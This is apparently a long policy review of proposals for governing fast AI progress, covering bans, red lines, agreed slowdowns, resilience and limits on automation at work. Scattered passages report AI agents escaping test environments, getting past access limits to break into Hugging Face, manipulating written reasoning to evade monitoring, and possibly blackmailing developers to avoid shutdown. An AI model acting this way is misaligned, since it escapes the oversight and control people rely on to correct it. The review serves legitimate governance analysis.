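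The demand also places the burden of proof on developers, who could not remove the limit until self-improvement was safe. Winter and Bullock reject a similar rule, the strict precautionary principle, and object that it would prohibit transformative AI. That objection has less force against a limit on one research method than against a limit on AI as a whole, unless self-improvement turns out to be the only practical way to build transformative AI. Brakel does not specify what evidence of safety would be enough or who would judge it, so the limit could become permanent by default.

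### International red lines

A red line is an AI behavior or use that countries agree never to permit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines and put them into effect, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but their chief executives did not.

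The call did not specify what the red lines should be, which probably made it easier to sign. Many of the signatories had previously supported a statement with specific red lines, which would have banned AI systems that copied themselves without permission, sought power, carried out cyberattacks on their own or performed badly on tests to hide their abilities. These rules would leave nearly all ordinary uses of AI legal, and would even permit a superintelligence that did none of these things.

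Türk returned to the idea in a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on September 7, 2026, as Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. He asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification. He also suggested a possible line, calling AI "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Some existing systems may already have crossed that line, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported agents that escaped during tests.

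Governments had not reached any such agreement when Türk spoke, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. The European Union has binding prohibitions on some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behavior or recognizing emotions at work, but they do not limit how capable an AI system may be.

American opposition is a large obstacle to an international agreement. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes its development as a race the United States must win. Without American participation, an agreement would not bind the companies Türk criticized by name, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

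### Would a ban give governments too much power?

A government that could forbid a whole line of research might abuse that power. It might inspect rivals more harshly than friends, or use the search for illegal AI as an excuse to monitor its citizens. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has an online supplement that answers this objection under the heading *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*

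Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons. Treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism, and they see no reason why banning one more technology would. They agree that governments should need a very strong reason to intervene, but think superintelligence easily provides one. The treaties they want would also forbid governments from building it, so no state could take over the work it had banned companies from doing.

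Yudkowsky and Soares add that enforcement need not intrude on most people's lives, because building a leading AI system now takes a huge number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could watch large data centers and ignore home computers. The two accept that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop within about ten years, and would prevent this by restricting further research into chips and algorithms.

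The reply is convincing about ordinary users but less so about researchers. Restricting which ideas about algorithms a university may explore is far more intrusive than counting chips in a data center, and it would give the government some control over science and publication. Without such restrictions, better algorithms could make training cheap enough for people to break the ban at home, and enforcement would then require the surveillance that critics fear.

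Whether a ban would bind governments, as promised, also depends on how legislators write it. In the summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but they do not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The bill would also let the new department choose which companies receive charters, and a president could use that power to reward allies. Congress could reduce these dangers by explicitly binding federal agencies and giving companies the right to challenge the department's decisions in court.

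## The case for an agreed slowdown

Supporters of an agreed slowdown want AI to keep improving, but slowly enough for safety research and public institutions to keep up. Unlike Sanders and Casar, they expect to build far more capable systems eventually. They want developers to slow down together, since a company that stopped alone could lose its place to a competitor. Some of the most prominent supporters run or work for the companies that would have to slow down.

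### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. This is weaker than the call for an industrywide pause that Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The essay describes what a credible pause would need and promises research on ways for developers to check that others have really stopped. If such methods existed, Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the essay does not commit Anthropic to slowing down before then.

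Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause would require several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The companies would have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and on who would judge whether those conditions had been met. Otherwise, a company that believed it had made a safety breakthrough could declare the pause over while its rivals disagreed.

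Verification is the hardest part of an agreed slowdown. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many ordinary uses. Any developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have solved similar problems before, for example under the US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But Favaro and Clark point out that such arrangements took decades to build, and they do not think AI leaves that much time.

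### Pachocki's warning and a common limit

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted Pachocki's essay and called it important.

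Pachocki's concern is partly technical. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less effective because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. OpenAI's internal results also give Pachocki a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, also called *An Alien Mind*, 2026). Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he thinks the problem needs broader intervention.

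His plan also includes automated researchers that would work on alignment. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", 2026) objects that this would use a system people cannot understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. The commentary concedes that scientists have sometimes learned about the world with tools they did not yet understand. Still, a slowdown meant to give people time would achieve less if they spent it waiting for AI to do the work.

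In November, Pachocki proposed a common limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Developers would not go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply whether people or AI systems had done the research.

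But the companies' figures are not directly comparable. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, this lowers the perplexity per token, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they were. Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They would still include a perplexity limit among other measures.

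### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think that slowing down made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling agents. Two developments changed his mind. First, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

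He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
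- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic already publishes safety reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic committed to these evaluations immediately and had begun working with evaluators by November.

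That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block the release, training or internal deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

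Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei attributing the delay to a higher standard for alignment and for the security of the model's weights, not to any incident.

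None of this amounts to a general pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe. This is hard to reconcile with the June essay, in which Anthropic expected to join a verified pause under certain conditions. Perhaps he considers those conditions too unlikely to plan for. Either way, other companies and governments cannot tell from the two statements whether Anthropic would accept a verified pause if offered one.

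### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how far these measures would postpone important milestones. One milestone is the full automation of AI research. Another is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026) gives the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | Median postponement |
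|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automated AI research: about 2 weeks; white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automated AI research: about 2 months; white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. During the six-week delay, its staff and existing AI systems can keep looking for better methods. When pretraining begins in January, the company can use whatever they have found, so it recovers most of the lost time.

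A waiting period has a larger effect because each new model starts helping with research later, which delays the next model as well. The effect is still limited because researchers would continue to work with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not delay it by the year or two he wants.

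These estimates are uncertain. Lifland's are medians from a wide range of outcomes, and he thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm his, because they come from the same model. The estimates for the longer waits also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The 2-to-3-day figure measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not whether the next model will be safer. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But the estimate seriously weakens the hope that short delays in training will give governments time to pass laws.

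### Two fuller designs

Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project want a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so American companies probably could not do it alone. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI, as part of a wider set of policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before the United States adopts serious regulation at home.

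To get there, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, which would allow more time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, American developers would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. The United States would also look for ways to slow China down. Lifland mainly wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human survival until researchers know with high confidence how to make it safe. While an agreement lasted, developers might therefore face limits almost as strict as under the halt that Barnett and Scher want, but Lifland would let development resume if China refused to take part.

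Amodei would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Regulators would mostly have to measure computing power to enforce a cap, whereas Amodei's rule would require them to decide whether a model was safe enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes over that question.

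Another design would slow AI development only after it crossed a threshold that governments had agreed on in advance. Developers would then pause briefly while an international convention met to decide how to govern what came next. The threshold could be the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, when AI automates half of machine learning researchers' work. Companies would face little burden if an acceleration never came, and governments might accept a short pause more readily than years of limits.

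The delegates would have very little time to settle questions that normally take years, so governments would need draft agreements ready before the convention began. Governments would also need to know promptly when a company had crossed the threshold, perhaps with a system it had never released. The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that the pause would have to cover more than large training runs. Otherwise, researchers could continue to improve their methods during the pause and soon make up the lost time.

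### Can companies that profit from speed slow down?

Companies that compete to build the best AI have strong reasons to delay less than they promise. Anthropic published its June essay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it may have trained before the pause. On the day Pachocki published his warning, OpenAI reported that its research staff got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves.

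Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy makes the race worse. Amodei hopes that a successful, careful company will push its competitors to raise their safety standards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that such a company also pushes them to move faster, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

The companies' proposals for regulation may also serve their interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques the rules OpenAI has suggested and finds that OpenAI describes federal preemption, which would override state laws, in much more detail than thresholds or methods for measuring AI. Lawmakers who adopted the detailed parts first could weaken existing rules before the new ones worked.

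Some of Amodei's proposals would burden his own company. He opposes broad preemption, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, and would let the government block their models. Anthropic has also accepted outside evaluators and delayed a major product in a competitive market. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they do not show that Anthropic would slow down for a year, or that it would continue its 14-day experiment if a rival overtook it.

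Distrust of AI companies is a good reason to reject voluntary promises, but it is also a reason to support an agreement that outsiders can enforce. OpenAI itself argues that the pace of AI should be decided democratically rather than by any single company. People who doubt the companies' motives could act on that argument by putting the limits into law.

### Would a pause only help rivals?

Favaro and Clark concede most of this objection. They write that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" without a wider agreement, because another company would take the lead. If the new leader were less careful, the pause could increase the risk. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

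However, if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, rivals probably gain little from it. The objection that rivals would gain is much stronger against a long halt by one company, but few supporters of a slowdown propose one.

A slowdown in the United States alone would leave China free to continue. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room for a short slowdown but not for the many years Lifland wants. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American models and methods, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. The group therefore now thinks it may be better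 to start with rules in the United States and extend them abroad later, reversing the order in *Plan A*.

That reply is persuasive only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work. It would lose force as they caught up, because they would have less to gain by copying. An international agreement would avoid this problem, but China would need a reason to sign. Huxiu's commentary argues that a slowdown would prevent the country that is behind from ever catching up, and that audits and mandatory standards would turn the leaders' advantage into law. It recommends that China keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to build rather than a reason to slow down. An agreement that froze the current ranking would do little to answer this complaint, so negotiators might have to offer China something in return, such as access to the benefits of AI or a say in when development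 could resume.

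## The case for ordinary regulation and resilience

Some researchers, notably the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should not organize AI policy around an intelligence explosion. They expect AI to change society much more slowly than it improves in the laboratory. They would instead regulate particular uses of AI and build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

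### Why faster research need not mean faster change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the economy. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people to rely on that product. An AI company can speed up the first step by itself, but the later steps depend on customers, regulators and working habits.

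Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Kapoor and Narayanan see a similar lag with AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The survey is too old to measure adoption today, but it illustrates that many people can try a tool without depending on it.

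The danger of real-world mistakes also slows learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement but took more than two decades, because they could not safely let an unreliable car practice on every road.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI's effects would arrive gradually even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. An intelligence explosion might produce a thousand promising drugs in a week, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials.

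The argument works better for benefits than for harms. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. An AI company can likewise use a new model in its own research immediately.

They therefore make a separate argument about loss of control, which is that a highly capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, such as access to money, machines or infrastructure. Companies could withhold that power by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. OpenAI's agents got past such limits before they broke into Hugging Face, though better security engineering might have stopped them.

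### How the position has changed

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for the world that would follow one. They have since become more open to the possibility. In November of that year, they co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Lifland and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that the world would not be normal if, within a decade, companies deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

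Narayanan (2026) told machine learning researchers in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, with people doing more of the work that complements AI.

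By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced a research organization that will study, among other things, how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research.

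Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society and with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. The first group includes many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. In medicine, the first group promises rapid cures, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations or redesigning the agencies that approve them.

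This newer position depends less on predicting that an explosion will not happen. Its main claim is that institutions will determine how much good or harm AI does, which could be true at almost any speed of progress that leaves them time to act.

### What governments would do

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI before restricting it. Officials could fund research into how criminals use AI, require companies to report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. These measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology.

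Other measures strengthen the targets of an attack. Governments could pay experts to use AI tools to probe the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids for flaws, and reward people who report them. To prevent biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances. A terrorist with a recipe would still need ingredients and equipment, so these controls could stop an attack whether or not AI supplied the recipe.

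Governments would also help people benefit from AI, through training, open public data and stronger safety nets for those who lose work. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed.

Interest in resilience extends well beyond these authors. Jackson (2026), in the RAND publication *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience." Governments have done much less. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment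 Institute essay, call the governments' record underwhelming and blame the federal government's difficulty passing laws, funding programs and coordinating its agencies.

### Where they part from those preparing for an explosion

Much of this program overlaps with that of Chan and colleagues, who also want company reporting, outside audits, more expertise in government and better defenses against biological attacks. In Asterisk, the two sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

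Chan and colleagues would consider speed limits and prepared halts for AI companies, but Kapoor and Narayanan set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is extraordinary in their sense if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

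This test counts against some restrictions more than others. A ban on releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would burden a company for other people's crimes. A limit on the speed of automated research would also be precautionary, but it would restrain the company whose own systems might escape control. It also wouldn't bypass the normal process if Congress enacted it after ordinary debate.

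The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their account of safety. He argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such rules would have to become steadily harsher. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A government that relied on keeping dangerous AI scarce would eventually have to control which models people could publish.

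Open models are another point of conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously favor releasing them because competition and wide access help defenders and avoid dependence on a few companies. They admit that releasing models could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one is possible. This is a serious drawback for someone preparing for an intelligence explosion, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

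The two sides also disagree about how much depends on alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan expect monitoring and restricted access to keep working as AI improves, since people will have AI tools of their own. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail against AI that is much more capable than humans, so it treats solving alignment as essential.

### Steering AI toward helping workers

Governments and companies could also influence what kind of AI people build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that the industry devotes too much research to replacing human labor and too little to helping people do more. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a related proposal in *Steering technological progress* (2026). Even before today's chatbots, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticized the pursuit of autonomous systems for concentrating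 power in an engineering elite.

Unger and Narayanan's main technical proposal is the "white box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person can step in while it works. In their thought experiment, coding agents produce only finished programs that no human can read, so programmers can accept or reject the result but not improve it. Real agents write readable code, so a programmer can correct one line and let the agent continue. Unger and Narayanan want lawyers, doctors and scientists to be able to step in the same way. They also want agents to respond quickly enough for a real conversation, because someone who waits 20 minutes for each answer is delegating rather than collaborating.

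Unlike a ban on workplace automation, steering would leave employers free to automate. Unger and Narayanan think automation is sometimes clearly good, so tedious jobs could still disappear. They favor a market-driven approach and say some businesses are already turning to collaborative tools after disappointing attempts at full automation.

The same technology can assist workers or replace them. To build white-box agents, developers need detailed records of how professionals work, and companies are already collecting such records to train AI to replace them. An employer might also use a very helpful agent to do the same work with half the staff.

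Agents that explained their steps in AI research could help employees understand the work they approve, which would address the concern raised in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. But a company racing its rivals would be tempted to remove human approval whenever it slowed the work.

### The case against new rules

Others would reject even much of the ordinary regulation that Kapoor and Narayanan support. Winter and Bullock describe one of them, Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who defends "permissionless innovation," under which people may develop and sell AI without asking the government first. Officials would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. Congress would not need a special law against using AI to defraud customers, for example, because fraud is already illegal.

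Supporters point out that governments have often regulated new technologies badly. In a common example, strict nuclear energy rules meant to prevent accidents may also have kept a useful source of power from growing. Rules against speculative AI risks could repeat that mistake. Supporters also expect competition to reward safe products, and Winter and Bullock grant that this argument has some merit.

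*AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that small, well-organized groups can win rules that protect them at everyone else's expense, and that governments have little incentive to care about misaligned AI. It also claims that no government would seriously consider regulating misaligned AI. The American bills on superintelligence and shutdown powers have weakened that claim, but not the worry about organized interests. An established AI company could still lobby for licensing rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

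President Trump has objected to international controls on the grounds that the United States has a race to win. That objection applies most directly to rules that would slow American companies, and much less to reporting requirements or hospital security.

Market pressure works best when customers can see a defect and go elsewhere. It is a weak safeguard against a system that a company uses only internally, because most of the people at risk are not its customers. Existing law also applies mainly after someone has been harmed, which is too late for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

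New rules can help a technology spread. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of small drones, which became much more common after American aviation authorities set clear requirements in 2016. A 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid also helped online commerce. These cases are a reason not to oppose every new rule, though neither involved a risk as uncertain as an intelligence explosion.

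### Could resilience come in time?

In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that AI would probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems would be so capable that estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter. If that is right, resilience could come too late. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. If hospitals and power companies started securing their systems now and needed only a quarter of that time, they would still finish after the 10-year window had closed.

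Kapoor and Narayanan's own view that institutions are slow to adopt useful technology strengthens this reply. If they are right, institutions will probably be slow to adopt defenses too, while attackers can move immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early computer worms and teenage hackers did great damage before security caught up.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would gain only a few months, so societies will need defenses anyway. Some of those defenses could also arrive quickly. A laboratory that sells synthetic genetic material can start checking orders long before a country finishes modernizing its hospitals. But a few months would be more useful to a government already building defenses, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see value in testing models before release to give defenders a head start.

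Resilience offers less protection against a loss of control. Better software and vaccines would make an attack harder, but they might not stop a system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could repair them. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will ever be that far ahead of people who have AI tools. But they advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That would require some of the early preparation that Chan and colleagues recommend.

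## The case for limiting automation at work

Unions and legislators who want to reserve some jobs for people argue that automation threatens livelihoods and weakens workers' bargaining power, that some work is unsafe without a person in charge, and that people value being served by another person. These arguments don't depend on predicting an intelligence explosion, because a truck driver can lose a job to software even if AI research never accelerates.

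### The labor case

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) sets out the economic part of this case. Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, commissioned the report from the committee's minority staff. By the staff's figures, American productivity has risen 150% since 1973 and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by almost $30 a week. The pay figure excludes benefits such as health insurance and partly reflects shorter working hours. The staff expect AI to widen the gap unless workers gain more say over how companies use it.

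Supporters of limits also doubt that displaced workers can find other work as easily as in the past. For example, learning to code won't help a factory worker find a job if AI takes over coding too.

Employers can profit from automation before they install any, because workers who could be replaced find it harder to demand a raise. Some companies sell self-driving trucks partly on this basis. Kodiak told investors that rising driver wages were a "problem" for its technology to solve. Aurora promised to cut customers' driver costs by 24 to 40% and listed "no workers compensation" as an advantage.

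The staff's most striking estimate is also their weakest. It says that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including those of 89% of fast food and counter workers and 40% of registered nurses. The staff produced it by asking ChatGPT to go through the federal government's catalog of job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and machines could perform. They acknowledge ChatGPT's limitations and call the result one potential future. Even if ChatGPT identified the tasks correctly, employers might not find AI cheaper than people, and patients might not accept it in place of a nurse.

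### How many jobs AI has taken so far

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in the United States, where unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

The count leaves out much of what worries unions, such as hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, because it includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It could also include some cuts that companies blamed on AI to avoid admitting weak sales. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

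The layoffs have not risen steadily. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, construction tied to data centers employs about 319,000 more people than expected from the normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit a graphic designer who has just lost a job to AI.

The recent lull may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, many of the layoffs could come at once in the next recession, when other employers are not hiring either. The harm to each worker can also be large. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and older suffer most, and that finding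 a job takes about five weeks longer.

So far, AI has eliminated far fewer jobs than the Senate staff's scenario would suggest. That weakens the case for a broad emergency ban, but it does not address the concerns of dockworkers who want protection before their work is automated.

### The port contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have won protection from automation by contract. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers agreed on terms that cover 24,000 container workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 30, 2030, according to *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*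 (ILA, 2025).

The contract forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction," Supply Chain Dive reported. Employers must also consult the union much earlier when buying new equipment or software. The contract still allows partial automation, and Fortune (2025) reported that ports gained more freedom to introduce it if they also hire new workers. A port could therefore install a crane that lifts most containers by itself, but it could not use the crane to replace everyone on the dock.

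The union fears that semi-automated cranes will replace its members. Port operators and shipping companies say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. It is too early to know how the contract has affected employment or shipping costs. It expires in 2030, so both sides will be able to renegotiate it with better evidence, which would be harder with a permanent law.

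### Human drivers in self-driving trucks

In California, unions have tried to get a similar rule through legislation. A 2023 bill would have banned self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds from public roads unless a human driver was on board. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the California Labor Federation, called driverless trucks dangerous and estimated that removing the drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, Fortune (2023) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a similar one the next year. The second bill would also have required state officials to evaluate the technology's performance after several years of testing, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024).

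California has since moved toward allowing driverless heavy trucks. Its Department of Motor Vehicles wrote rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy them, and the Teamsters union sued in August 2026, according to *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (CBS News, 2026). Within two weeks, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to begin testing, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026).

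The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). This seems high for one state. The Senate staff's table implies that the entire country has about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers, and 400,000 is almost a fifth of that. The union's figure may include delivery drivers and other workers.

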